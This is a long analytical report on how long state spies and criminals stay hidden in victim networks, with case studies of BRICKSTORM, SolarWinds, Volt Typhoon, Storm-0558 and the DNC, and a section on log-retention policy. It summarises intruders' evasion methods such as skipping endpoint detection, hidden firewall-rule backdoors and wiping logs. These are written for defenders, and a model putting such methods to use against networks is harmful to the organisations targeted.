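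The thefts from Oracle's E-Business Suite in 2025 are easier to interpret, because the thieves eventually identified themselves. Charrier and colleagues date the first exploitation to 9 August, and the extortion emails went out in late September. A victim that learned of the theft from one of those emails could have had a dwell time of about seven weeks, compared with a median of five days for ransomware victims who heard from their attacker. The Oracle thieves used a zero-day, encrypted nothing and apparently went unnoticed at many organisations until they sent the emails.

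The intruders' behavior helps explain the difference between the two sets of cases. Most of the intruders in Sophos's cases got in with compromised identities and then moved around the network, where someone could notice them. The Oracle thieves took documents from the application they had broken into. Criminals can evidently hide for weeks if they do very little, but they have to reveal themselves to demand a ransom.

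### Are short espionage intrusions missing from the data?

Part of the gap could arise because responders seldom see minor incidents. Ransomware victims can hardly avoid calling for help, but a company that catches a spy on the second day may not bother, and Verizon points out that breach-reporting laws often don't cover the secrets spies steal. Responders may also fail to recognise a short espionage intrusion, because an intruder whom the victim throws out on the first day has usually done nothing that would distinguish a spy from a thief.

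For missing short cases to explain the whole gap between espionage and ransomware, the data would have to omit nine espionage cases for every ten it includes, all of them detected within nine days. This estimate assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an undetected intrusion has the same chance of being discovered each day. With a median of 122 days, about 5% of espionage cases would then be detected within nine days, and the missing cases would have to raise that share to half.

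The espionage median may be too high because spies caught early are hard to identify as spies. Mandiant lists no known motive for 37% of its clusters, compared with 16% labelled as espionage. Suppose the unlabelled clusters contain the same proportion of spies as the labelled ones, that clusters are a fair guide to cases, and that victims caught all these extra spies within nine days. The espionage median would then fall from 122 days to about 40. Even with this generous allowance for mislabelling, espionage stays hidden more than four times as long as ransomware. A similar correction would lower the ransomware median too, since a gang thrown out on the first day is just as hard to label. Neither correction covers cases that never reached a responder, and nobody outside the victims knows how many of those there are.

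Missing short cases also can't explain the longest intrusions. None of Mandiant's ransomware cases lasted more than a year, and only 3.7% lasted more than six months. Among the other cases, 12.9% lasted more than six months and 7.0% more than a year. Adding short cases would lower these percentages but wouldn't remove the long intrusions. Spies who are never caught are missing too, and including them would raise the espionage median.

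### Which causes the data can separate

The groups of intruders differ in ways that allow some comparisons.

| Intruders | Do they announce themselves? | Visible damage? | Do they gain by staying? | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gangs (Mandiant) | In 44% of cases | Yes | Little | Median 9 days |
| Oracle data thieves (Charrier and colleagues) | Yes, by email | No | Little | Up to about 7 weeks for those who learned from the email |
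| Card thieves (Quartz) | No | No | Yes | Often months or longer |
| North Korean IT workers (Mandiant) | Sometimes, if they turn to extortion | Rarely | Yes | Median 122 days |
| Spies (Mandiant) | No | Rarely | Yes | Median 122 days |

The ransom note is the easiest cause to isolate, because Mandiant publishes separate median dwell times for victims who heard from the attacker and victims who did not, but it explains only a small part of the gap. The IT workers show that an intruder can stay undetected for months without zero-days or custom tools. Criminals also use edge devices and stolen passwords, but they don't always stay undetected for long.

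The effect of incentives is much harder to separate from the effect of quiet behaviour. An intruder who gains by staying will avoid doing damage, work slowly and choose places where nobody is looking, so the motive and the methods nearly always appear together. The main exception is the Oracle thieves, who were quiet without wanting to stay. Their dwell time fell between those of the ransomware gangs and the spies, but one campaign is not enough to measure either effect.

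These figures also can't show how much state funding lengthens dwell time, or how much longer a spy stays undetected on an edge device than on a laptop. Mandiant reports dwell time by motive and by who detected the intrusion, but not by the kind of machine the intruder used. Even a breakdown by machine wouldn't isolate the device's effect, because the most careful spies may be the ones who choose edge devices, and they would probably stay hidden longer than average on any machine.

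## How long did known state espionage operations stay hidden, and what exposed them?

Data from incident responders' cases give typical dwell times but rarely show how a particular intrusion was discovered. Governments and security firms have published enough about six state operations to reconstruct at least part of how long each stayed hidden and what exposed it. Most of the names below are security firms' labels for a group or its malware. SolarWinds is a software company that the intruders broke into, and Littleton is a small town in Massachusetts with its own electricity and water utility.

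| Operation | Earliest known access | Detection | Dwell time | Who noticed, and by what sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM | Often unknown | From March 2025, victim by victim | 393 days on average | Responders and victims, from malware on appliances or in backups |
| UNC6201 | Mid-2024 | By February 2026 | At most about 20 months from the earliest known access | Mandiant, from live traffic to known malware |
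| SolarWinds (the company) | January 2019 or before | 12 December 2020 | At least 22 months | FireEye, another victim, from a second phone on an employee's account |
| Volt Typhoon, longest cases | Early 2019 or before | By February 2024 | At least 5 years | US agencies; sign not public |
| Volt Typhoon, Littleton | February 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 262 to 289 days | The FBI; sign not public |
| Salt Typhoon, US telecoms | Around late 2022 | By late 2024 | Months; the campaign ran for up to 2 years | US agencies and industry, partly from seized servers |
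| Storm-0558, State Department | 15 May 2023, perhaps earlier | 15 June 2023 | At least 31 days | The State Department, from detailed mail logs |

### BRICKSTORM and the Dell appliances

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reported an average dwell time of 393 days in September 2025, after Mandiant had spent six months investigating break-ins at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. An intrusion of average length discovered in those six months would have begun between February and August 2024. Google links the break-ins to UNC5221 and related clusters, which it suspects have ties to China.

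The intruders put the backdoor on appliances that can't run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, and they also avoided EDR when they needed something from a computer that could run it. In at least two cases, they used vCenter, VMware's software for managing virtual machines, to copy an entire server that held passwords. They never switched the copy on, so its security software never ran, but they could still open its disk and take the files. In one logged case, an intruder made and deleted such a copy within 28 minutes.

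The 393-day figure is presumably too low for the many victims whose logs no longer went back to the break-in. In several cases, the intruders' backdoor was no longer on the machines, and investigators found it only in old backups.

The intruders also monitored the investigators. At one victim, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had started, with a timer that kept it from sending traffic until a date months away. An investigator who looked only for suspicious traffic during those months would have missed it.

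*From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, February 2026) described a related cluster, UNC6201, that had exploited a zero-day in Dell's RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines since at least mid-2024. The flaw was a default administrator password written into the product's files. Anyone who knew it could upload a program and take full control of the appliance. Mandiant found the flaw while examining several of these appliances at one victim, where BRICKSTORM and a newer backdoor, GRIMBOLT, were communicating with the intruders' server. Analysts reviewed past web requests to an appliance and saw that someone had logged in as the administrator before the compromise.

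On some vCenter servers, UNC6201 also used firewall rules to hide its way back in. When a connection contained a secret string, the rules added its sender to an approved list and redirected that sender's traffic to another port for the next five minutes. The server treated everyone else normally, so a defender testing it from outside would have seen nothing odd.

The intruders replaced BRICKSTORM with GRIMBOLT in September 2025, the same month Google published its account of BRICKSTORM. Ukhanov and colleagues can't tell whether this was a planned upgrade or a reaction to the investigations. The new backdoor used the same server as the old one, which made the two easy to connect. Mandiant gives no exact date of detection, so the 20 months in the table run from the earliest known exploitation to publication. Detection therefore took at most 20 months from that exploitation, and the stay at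 any one victim may have been shorter.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. The intruders got into the system that builds Orion from its source code and used it to add a backdoor, SUNBURST, to the updates. Customers installed the backdoor when they installed those updates.

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* gave the company's first timeline, which began with suspicious activity in September 2019. The intruders tested whether they could alter an Orion release that October, began adding SUNBURST on 20 February 2020 and removed it from the company's systems in June. Nobody told SolarWinds about the intrusion until 12 December, which made the dwell time about 15 months. Four months after publishing this timeline, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had been inside since at least January 2019, nine months before the October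 test, which lengthened the dwell time to at least 22 months. The company still didn't know exactly when or how they had first got in.

Several organizations came close to finding the SolarWinds intrusion earlier. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* cites Wired's reporting that in late May 2020 the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion, but didn't grasp what it had found. SolarWinds later identified two customer complaints that were probably related. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two security companies, but none of them found the cause.

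FireEye, the security firm that then owned Mandiant, made the discovery, which its chief executive described to Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021). In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee hadn't registered the phone.

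More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case almost round the clock. The company announced on 8 December that it had been attacked, before it knew how the intruders had got in. After running out of other leads, its analysts took the Orion software apart and found SUNBURST. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and the next day published ways to detect the backdoor. About four months later, on 15 April 2021, the US and British governments named Russia's foreign intelligence service as the culprit (Ashdown, 2021).

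The intruders stayed hidden in FireEye's network for much less time than in SolarWinds'. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports Mandia's testimony that they would work for three hours one day and then stay away for a week. They were also busy with at least 60 other organisations. An intruder who works only a few hours a week gives a victim few chances to notice, even over several months.

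The discovery was partly luck. The intruders might have avoided registering a phone, or the employee might have just bought one, which would have made the registration look normal. The intruders had also chosen a victim that investigates break-ins, and most organisations couldn't have taken Orion apart. According to The Washington Times (2021), the Senate intelligence committee raised the concern that the US government might never have found the intrusion by itself. The near miss at the Justice Department makes that concern reasonable, though it also suggests that someone else might have worked it out eventually.

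### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that breaks into American power, water, transport and communications networks. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners found signs that the group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years. They judge that it is preparing to sabotage the networks in a crisis or war, so this isn't purely an espionage case.

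An intruder preparing for sabotage has even more reason to stay quiet than a spy, because it only needs its access to work on the day of the attack, while a spy has to keep taking information for the access to be useful. After stealing passwords, Volt Typhoon did very little except learn about the network and return occasionally for current passwords. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. It rarely used malware, deleted selected logs and, in some cases, may have avoided logging in outside office hours.

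The first public sign of the group came from Guam. According to GigaLaw's *Microsoft, NSA Express Concerns Over Chinese Code Found in Guam*, American intelligence agencies and Microsoft found the group's code in telecommunications systems there around February 2023. They disclosed the discovery in May, and US agencies later concluded the intrusion was part of a much broader campaign.

The FBI had identified the utility in Littleton as one of about 200 victims of that campaign. On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, a manager there took a call from someone who claimed to be from the FBI and asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email. He thought it was a scam. According to the American Public Power Association, he called the local FBI office to check but wasn't convinced until federal agents arrived on Monday.

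The intrusion was probably detected sooner than the 10 months or more than 300 days given in news reports. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* dates the first access to February 2023. The FBI called the week before Thanksgiving, which makes it 17 November. Even if the intruders got in on 1 February, the call came 289 days later. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* attributes the higher figure to Dragos, a firm that sells security monitoring for industrial equipment. Dragos most likely counted the intruders' whole stay. After the call, federal officials asked to keep watching them, which left the network exposed for about another month.

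Littleton was still installing Dragos's sensors when the FBI told the utility about the intrusion, though some had already been running for a month or two. The sensors did help confirm where the intruders had been, and Dragos (2025) presents the case as a success for its products. Littleton had an unpatched firewall, and an administrator's password gave access to the whole network, so the intruders didn't need to be especially skilled to stay there.

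Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to US officials, the campaign had been under way for up to two years and had gone undetected for months. The two-year figure covers the whole campaign, so the dwell time at individual companies may have been shorter.

CISA had already seen the group on federal networks. "We saw this before we understood it was Salt Typhoon," its director, Jen Easterly, said, according to CyberScoop. The agency's staff had detected the intrusion but hadn't yet linked it to the right cluster, and had filed it as a separate campaign under another name. CISA then helped the government get court orders to seize virtual servers the intruders were renting. Data from those servers exposed many of the victims and, together with tips from industry, led investigators to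 the telecoms.

### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The group had one of these keys, made in 2016 for consumer accounts, and could sign its own tokens. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, these tokens also worked on government and business accounts.

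The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, credits the State Department with discovering the intrusion. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of every time someone opened a mail item. Its security staff had written a rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to spot odd patterns in that log. They noticed anomalies on 15 June, saw several alerts from the rule the next day and contacted Microsoft. The department investigated even though the activity could have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before.

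The earliest access that Microsoft identified was on 15 May, which gives a dwell time of 31 days. However, Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, so on 15 June they would normally have gone back only to 16 May. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. There is some evidence for a mid-May start, because the group set up its first known server for the operation then, but investigators may have missed an earlier one.

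The theft of the key probably went unnoticed for much longer. Microsoft realised on 26 June 2023 that someone else was using the key. It suspects, without direct evidence, that the group stole it during an earlier intrusion between April and August 2021, which would mean the theft went undiscovered for 22 to 26 months. The theft came to light only because the group used the key against a customer that was monitoring for intrusions. Microsoft tested 46 explanations, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, but nine months after the discovery it still couldn't say how or when the group had got the key.

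### What gave the intruders away

In two of the six operations, a victim noticed first, and both victims were unusual. A leading security firm discovered the SolarWinds operation, and a government department with specially written alerts and a log it paid extra for discovered Storm-0558. Most of the other victims in both operations learned from someone else. Mandia told Congress that the organisations breached through SolarWinds' Orion software had no idea until the police or a business partner told them. In Storm-0558, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

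Victims themselves detected 52% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 caseload, but most of those intruders weren't spies. That figure therefore doesn't mean a company's own staff will probably find a careful state group.

Suppliers and governments have an advantage because they can see many networks at once. Microsoft could search for passes signed with the stolen key across all its customers, and the government could seize a server that the intruders had used against many companies. No single telecom could have done either. But suppliers' and governments' methods often stay secret. How the FBI knew about Littleton is not public, and neither is the first clue in the five-year cases. That clue could have been an intelligence source, a seized server or a pattern in someone's network traffic.

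The intruders made mistakes, or at least took risks that didn't pay off. Registering a second phone to an employee's account exposed the group at FireEye, and reusing a server tied GRIMBOLT to BRICKSTORM. Storm-0558 had previously used better-hidden servers, but Microsoft thinks an earlier disruption forced it to use simpler ones, which were easier to identify once someone was looking. None of these choices was reckless. Registering a second phone, for example, is quite a good way to get past login codes if nobody asks the employee about it.

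The alerts weren't conclusive either. FireEye and the State Department each followed up an alert of a kind that usually turns out to be harmless. The Justice Department and SolarWinds' customers also had signs of an intrusion but couldn't interpret them. Better logs would have helped in some of these cases. In others, the organizations already had the evidence but lacked the time or skill to investigate it thoroughly.

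None of the six operations was clearly exposed by chance alone. Chance may have determined which victim noticed and when, but wherever the first clue is public, someone had prepared to look for intruders before it appeared. The intrusion that FireEye found might have stayed hidden much longer among a different group of victims.

### Why discoveries come in clusters

Once investigators find one intrusion, they can look for the same intruder elsewhere. They describe the malware, the servers it contacts and the intruder's actions in signatures, which other defenders can use to search their own networks. According to Google Cloud, FireEye publicly released its signatures for the Orion backdoor when it disclosed the backdoor on 13 December 2020. Anyone with an affected version of Orion could then check for an intrusion that they would not have known to look for a week earlier.

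The Justice Department said it learned of malicious activity in its email system on 24 December, according to Fortune's *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack* (2021). That was 11 days after FireEye published its signatures and seven months after the department noticed the odd traffic from its Orion server. By early January, CISA was investigating similar intrusions at organisations that didn't use Orion, according to its *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*.

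The disclosure also let investigators connect intrusions they had already found to a much larger operation. DomainTools cites earlier reports by Volexity, another security firm, of intrusions by the same group that had gone undetected for several years. One discovery can therefore expose ongoing intrusions and help attribute ones already found.

The number of victims a signature exposes depends on what it describes. The simplest signatures, the exact fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server, are quick to check but almost useless against BRICKSTORM, because Mandiant never saw the group use the same file or server address at two victims. Yoder and colleagues released YARA rules, which describe patterns of text or code that different versions of a program share. Several of Mandiant's customers found BRICKSTORM by running such rules over their backups. One of the later rules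 for GRIMBOLT includes spelling mistakes in the program's error messages, such as "Unkown message type", which an intruder may not think to correct.

Defenders can also search for behaviour, such as a firewall logging in to an office computer, which firewalls rarely need to do. These searches take more work and produce more false alarms, but they don't depend on the intruder reusing anything. All three kinds of signature become less useful once published, because the intruder can read them too.

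Clustering gives an intruder with many targets a disadvantage. Suppose each victim has a 2% chance of recognising the intrusion within a year without outside help, and that one discovery is enough to expose the rest. With $N$ victims, the chance that somebody discovers the campaign within the year is:

$$1 - 0.98^{N}$$

If each victim independently had a 2% chance of discovering the intrusion, the chance that at least one would is 33% for 20 victims and 87% for 100. In practice, a trick that fools one victim will often fool the others, so the chances aren't independent, and victims also differ greatly in skill. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of its customers through SUNBURST, although up to 18,000 had downloaded an affected version. The hacked customers were more likely than a smaller group to include one that could detect the intrusion, as FireEye did. A spy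 with a single target avoids this added risk, and that victim can't rely on anyone else to discover the intrusion first.

Clusters also complicate dwell-time statistics. Suppose an intruder breaks into one company in January 2024, another in May and a third in September, and a new signature exposes all three in March 2025. Their dwell times are 14, 10 and 6 months. The third company's is the shortest because it was broken into last, not because it had the best security. If the signature had come out six months later, all three dwell times would have been six months longer.

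A search also finds a different mix of intrusions from the one victims find on their own. Suppose spies begin 20 intrusions every month, and without a search victims would discover half of them after one month and half after a year. On any given day, about 10 of the quick cases and 120 of the slow ones are under way. A search that found them all would therefore find mostly slow cases, but it would also cut those short, after about six months on average. The mean dwell time in the search would be 5.6 months, compared with 6.5 months if nobody had searched. With other numbers, the mean from the search could be the higher of the two. The average for a campaign like BRICKSTORM therefore depends partly on when investigators began looking and partly on how well the intruders hid.

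### How typical are these cases?

These operations are well known because they were large, lasted a long time or reached important people. Storm-0558 got into the commerce secretary's email. If it had spent the same month reading a small manufacturer's email, there would have been no official inquiry and perhaps no public account. The cases are good evidence that a state group can stay hidden for years, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

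The 393-day average for BRICKSTORM comes from one campaign by a group that specialises in machines nobody monitors, so it does not represent espionage in general. Mandiant gives a median of 122 days for all its espionage cases in 2025. Part of the difference arises because one figure is a mean and the other a median. If the chance of detection were the same every day, a median of 122 days would correspond to a mean of 122 / ln 2, or about 176 days. BRICKSTORM's average is still more than twice that, so these intruders probably did stay hidden much longer than most spies Mandiant catches.

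The five-year figure for Volt Typhoon needs the most caution. It applies to some victims, and the agencies chose to mention it because it was so long. Littleton is a more ordinary victim, but its dwell time is public only because its managers were willing to talk about an embarrassing break-in. Few of the roughly 200 other organisations on the FBI's list have done the same. Intruders may have been in some of their networks for a few weeks and in others since 2019.

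Investigations of this kind also continue long after the first news reports. In August 2025, CISA and agencies from several countries published a new advisory on activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon, drawing on investigations that had continued until July (CISA, 2025). Any dwell time reported for such a campaign is provisional, because another victim may later find an earlier break-in.

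## How does a long dwell time affect the chance of identifying the intruder?

During a long stay, records of the break-in expire while the intruder is still inside, but each extra week also adds evidence as the intruder logs in, brings in new tools and has more chances to make mistakes. Whether the lost or the new evidence matters more depends on what investigators want to know. Sometimes a single file is enough to identify an intruder, even if investigators never find out what the intruder took.

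### What investigators look for

Investigators rarely have one conclusive clue. They compare several kinds of evidence with earlier intrusions, and some kinds last much longer than others. (Control servers are the machines from which an intruder sends commands to malware.)

| Evidence | How it helps | What wears it away | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Some groups favour particular flaws or devices | It is the oldest event, so its logs expire first | Sometimes an old backup of the device |
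| Malware | Groups reuse code | The intruder removes or replaces it | Copies in backups |
| Control servers | Two intrusions may share one | The intruder abandons them, and other customers take over the addresses | Addresses inside recovered malware |
| Working hours | They hint at a time zone | Logs that record the times expire | Dates on files, which an intruder can falsify |
| Choice of targets | It suggests what the intruder wanted | Logs of the files and mailboxes the intruder opened expire | The victim's identity, permanently |

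The evidence of how an intruder got in may lie outside the victim's network. In 42% of its latest cases, Sophos found that the intruder had used compromised credentials but could not determine how the intruder got them. A thief may have stolen the password long before anyone used it, perhaps from an employee's home computer, where the victim keeps no logs.

Server addresses quickly become outdated. The BRICKSTORM intruders used several commercial VPN services and probably also a network of hacked home and small-office routers. These addresses change so fast that Yoder and colleagues see little point in sharing them with other defenders.

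Evidence of an intruder's working hours survives as long as the logs do, but it is easy to misread. The same intruders mostly worked between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in China. In summer it is also 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in New York, and these victims were in the United States, where an intruder has a good reason to work at night. A long record could help to separate the two explanations because American clocks change twice a year and Chinese clocks don't. An intruder who keeps Chinese office hours would therefore seem to shift by an hour in the victim's local time, while one who follows the American night would not. A year of logs always includes two clock changes, but two weeks of logs usually include none.

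Some traces of an intrusion outlast ordinary logs. Windows servers keep a separate record of who has tried to connect to them, and it often goes back much further than the main event logs. Windows also records which folders a user has browsed. Neither record gives a full account of an intrusion, but an investigator who starts a year later may have little other evidence.

### How much of an intrusion the logs cover

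If an organisation keeps logs for $R$ days and an intrusion lasts $D$ days, the logs cover at most this share of it:

$$\min\left(1, \frac{R}{D}\right)$$

The table applies this to three dwell times from Mandiant: the overall median of 14 days, the espionage median of 122 and the BRICKSTORM average of 393. The last column estimates how often a spy's entry would fall outside the logs, assuming the same chance of detection every day and a median dwell time of 122 days.

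| Logs kept for | 14-day case | 122-day case | 393-day case | Espionage cases with entry lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 6% | 2% | 96% |
| 90 days | 100% | 74% | 23% | 60% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 47% | 35% |
| 1 year | 100% | 100% | 93% | 13% |
| 30 months | 100% | 100% | 100% | Under 1% |

Logs can cover a high percentage of an intrusion and still miss the break-in, because the missing part is always the beginning. A year of logs covers 93% of a 393-day intrusion but lacks the first 28 days.

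These shares are upper limits because the machine may not have recorded the right things. Missing logs were among the most common problems in Sophos's latest cases. Short retention caused some of the gaps, twice as often as a year earlier, but more often the logs were unavailable for other reasons. Old records also keep expiring after detection unless someone stops the deletion. A victim who keeps seven days of firewall logs and calls in responders a week after discovering the intrusion has lost every entry from before the discovery.

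Logs cover less of the intrusion if the intruder has already left. Suppose the engineering firm's intruder logged out for the last time on 30 April, 72 days before the agency telephoned. The firm's 90 days of logs would then cover only the last 18 days of a 58-day stay, or 31%. If the agency had called three weeks later, they would have covered none of it. A one-night intrusion can therefore be harder to trace than a year-long one that is still under way when someone investigates.

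According to Mandiant, intruders who wipe logs and falsify file dates can also make it nearly impossible to determine when data left the network. The usual defence is to copy each log entry to a separate system as soon as the machine writes it, and to raise an alarm if the entries stop. If an intruder then wipes the original log, the copy survives, and a break in the entries may reveal the intrusion.

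### What US agencies have to keep

After the SolarWinds intrusion, the White House budget office issued a log retention rule for federal agencies, M-21-31. The memo, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), requires agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. Those 30 months would cover all but a few of the espionage cases in the table.

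The rule made an exception for full packet capture, a complete copy of the traffic crossing a network, which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours. This record is the most likely to show what an intruder copied out, although encryption can hide the contents. A CISA spokesperson explained in Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) that three days is enough to check whether an alert is real without running up storage costs. That period is sensible for checking alerts, but it covers about 2% of the stay of a spy discovered after 122 days.

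Most agencies never met the rule. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the congressional watchdog, only three of 23 agencies had reached the required level by the August 2023 deadline. Another 17 were at the lowest level, meaning they had not fully met the requirements for even the most important logs, though some may have kept plenty of logs. The agencies told GAO that they lacked staff and had technical trouble with logging. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the data also became expensive to keep and that agencies needed new AI tools to make sense of it. In May 2026, GAO's logging recommendations to 19 agencies were all still open.

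Vought (2026) withdrew the rule that month in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, on the grounds that most agencies could not feasibly or affordably keep so much data of unclear use. The new minimum is six months of immediately searchable logs and a year of logs that take some extra work to retrieve. But only the top level of the memorandum's five-level scale requires both, and agencies have no deadline for reaching it. They have to reach the level below, which requires three months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. The difference hardly matters for attribution, since investigators can wait to retrieve archived logs.

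The deadlines run from the day CISA published its technical guidance. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, gives that date as 20 August 2026, so the first level is due on 18 December 2026 and the last compulsory one in July 2027. The first level requires six months of logs, from only half of the machines in each system. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* notes that the guidance also covers immutable storage, where logs cannot be changed once written. This would protect logs from an intruder who tries to delete them, provided they are stored there before the intruder reaches them.

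If agencies keep all the logs they are required to, the change makes attribution harder. By the estimate in the table, the share of espionage cases whose entry predates the logs rises from under 1% to 13%. But most agencies didn't keep the earlier 30 months of logs, so a year of logs would be an improvement if they actually kept it. It is still unknown whether they will.

### What a long stay gives away

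An intruder who stays has to keep doing things, and any of them could be a mistake. Suppose that on any given day there is a 0.5% chance that the intruder does something identifying, such as connecting once without a VPN. The chance of at least one such slip is 7% over 14 days, 46% over 122 days and 86% over 393 days. But if the slip appears only in logs, investigators can find it only while the logs last:

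$$P(\text{a slip still on record}) = 1 - 0.995^{\min(D,R)}$$

With 90-day logs, this chance stops rising at 36%, however long the intruder stays, but with a year of logs it reaches 84%. Short retention therefore loses records of both the entry point and most of the mistakes the intruder makes during a long stay.

Malware left on a machine doesn't expire in this way, and intruders who stay longer tend to use more of it. The BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one copy of the backdoor and kept two or more other hacked appliances in reserve. This made them harder to evict but gave investigators more places to find a sample. Intruders can also leave evidence when they try to remove their traces. In one case, they created an account to install the backdoor and deleted the account shortly afterwards, and the server logged both steps.

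If defenders discover an intrusion without alerting the intruder, they can also watch. They see new servers as the intruder starts using them, and they can record traffic that nobody would have stored for a year. The authorities therefore sometimes ask a victim to leave an intruder alone for a while, as they did at the utility in Littleton. This is risky for the victim because the intruder can go on stealing, and may change tools or leave after noticing the investigation.

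### Naming the intruder and knowing what was taken

A long dwell time interferes much more with working out what an intruder took than with linking the intrusion to a known cluster. Investigators may need only one good match, from any day of the intrusion, to make that link, but they need records of every day on which data could have left to work out what was taken.

Many victims of the BRICKSTORM intrusions had no logs from the time of the break-in, yet Google could still link the intrusions to UNC5221 and related clusters. However, Mandiant warns that victims who can't prove what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and tell customers about thefts that may not have happened.

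The same split appears in much shorter intrusions. Ransomware gangs usually give a name in their demands, so linking a case to a brand is easy. But Sophos could confirm data theft in only about half of its ransomware cases. It suspected theft in another 4% but could not prove it, mostly because firewall logs were missing. In cases of quiet data theft, Sophos knew that data had been taken but usually not who took it. These intrusions were probably short, and an intruder who stays briefly and uses ordinary tools leaves an analyst little evidence to match.

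No responder seems to publish attribution rates by dwell time, so any general rule is a judgement. Up to the retention limit, a longer stay should help investigators, because it adds evidence and none has expired yet. Beyond the limit, they lose the record of how the intruder got in and then, day by day, the record of what was taken. Their chance of naming the intruder probably falls much less, provided the intruder is still active when someone notices. It falls most when the intruder left long ago, cleaned up and has since abandoned the servers. The time since the intruder's last activity therefore probably matters more for attribution than the time since the first.

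### The FBI's calls to the Democratic Party

An investigation can also start outside the victim's organization, although the discussion so far has assumed that it starts with the victim. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. The switchboard sent the call to the help desk, which passed it to the head of IT, Yared Tamene. He described what followed under oath in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017).

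The agent said that intruders called the "Dukes" might be in the DNC's network and asked Tamene to look for a certain kind of web traffic, but gave no times or server addresses. Tamene's team searched its logs and found nothing. It found only one article about the Dukes, because other security firms called the same group APT29 or Cozy Bear and the team didn't make the connection. In November the agent mentioned Russians. In February 2016 he handed over a few strips of paper listing the times of suspicious traffic in December, with the addresses blacked out.

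The DNC still had its logs for those weeks, so short log retention doesn't explain the failure. Tamene's staff searched from November to January, in case of a mix-up over time zones, and again found nothing. Tamene had wondered whether the firewall was recording the right things and had a new one on order, but it couldn't recover past traffic that the old one had missed.

On 28 April 2016, his staff saw someone opening several users' password vaults. The intruder was Fancy Bear, a different Russian group from the one the FBI had warned about. The DNC hired the security firm CrowdStrike, whose tools also found Cozy Bear within days. The FBI had named that group as the intruder more than seven months earlier. Government Executive's *FBI Got Everything It Asked for in DNC Investigation* (2020) suggests that the FBI may have known of the intrusion since July 2015.

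Official secrecy accounts for part of this delay. Tamene was frustrated by the redactions in the FBI's information, and said that when the FBI finally provided timestamps, those alone were a huge help. But he wouldn't blame any single cause, and it is unclear whether full details would have been enough. Even an exact address would not have matched anything in the logs if the firewall had never recorded the traffic.

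### The Dutch view from inside Cozy Bear

de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* offers an explanation of how outsiders could know so much. In the summer of 2014, according to this Dutch newspaper, hackers from the Netherlands' intelligence service, the AIVD, broke into a computer network in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. Cozy Bear was working there, usually with about ten people at a time. The Dutch could follow the group's operations, and they also got into a security camera in the corridor outside its room. They compared pictures of everyone who came in with pictures of known Russian spies, and concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, ran the group.

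That November, the Dutch saw the group prepare to attack the US State Department and then get into its unclassified network. They warned the National Security Agency (NSA) through its liaison officer in The Hague. For 24 hours, American defenders used locations supplied by the Dutch to cut the intruders off from one control server after another. The intruders kept coming back through new ones. The NSA's deputy director later said that his agency could see how the attackers were changing their methods. De Volkskrant reports that the Dutch watched the group attack the Democratic Party the following summer.

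The story rests on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to comment, and the Dutch interior minister wouldn't address the report when asked, according to AP. Noack (2018) offers some support in *How a Dutch intelligence agency secretly hacked into the Kremlin's most notorious*, writing that officials had told The Washington Post that an unnamed Western ally had hacked the Russians' computers and office cameras. Some of those officials may also have been de Volkskrant's sources, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but the central claim seems likely to be true.

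The Dutch role is less certain in the DNC case than in the State Department case. De Volkskrant reports that Dutch access to the group lasted between one and two and a half years. If it lasted only one year, it ended around the time the group attacked the Democrats. Tamene understood that the FBI agent's information came from other intelligence agencies and was three weeks to a month old. That is consistent with a Dutch tip passed through Washington, but also with other sources.

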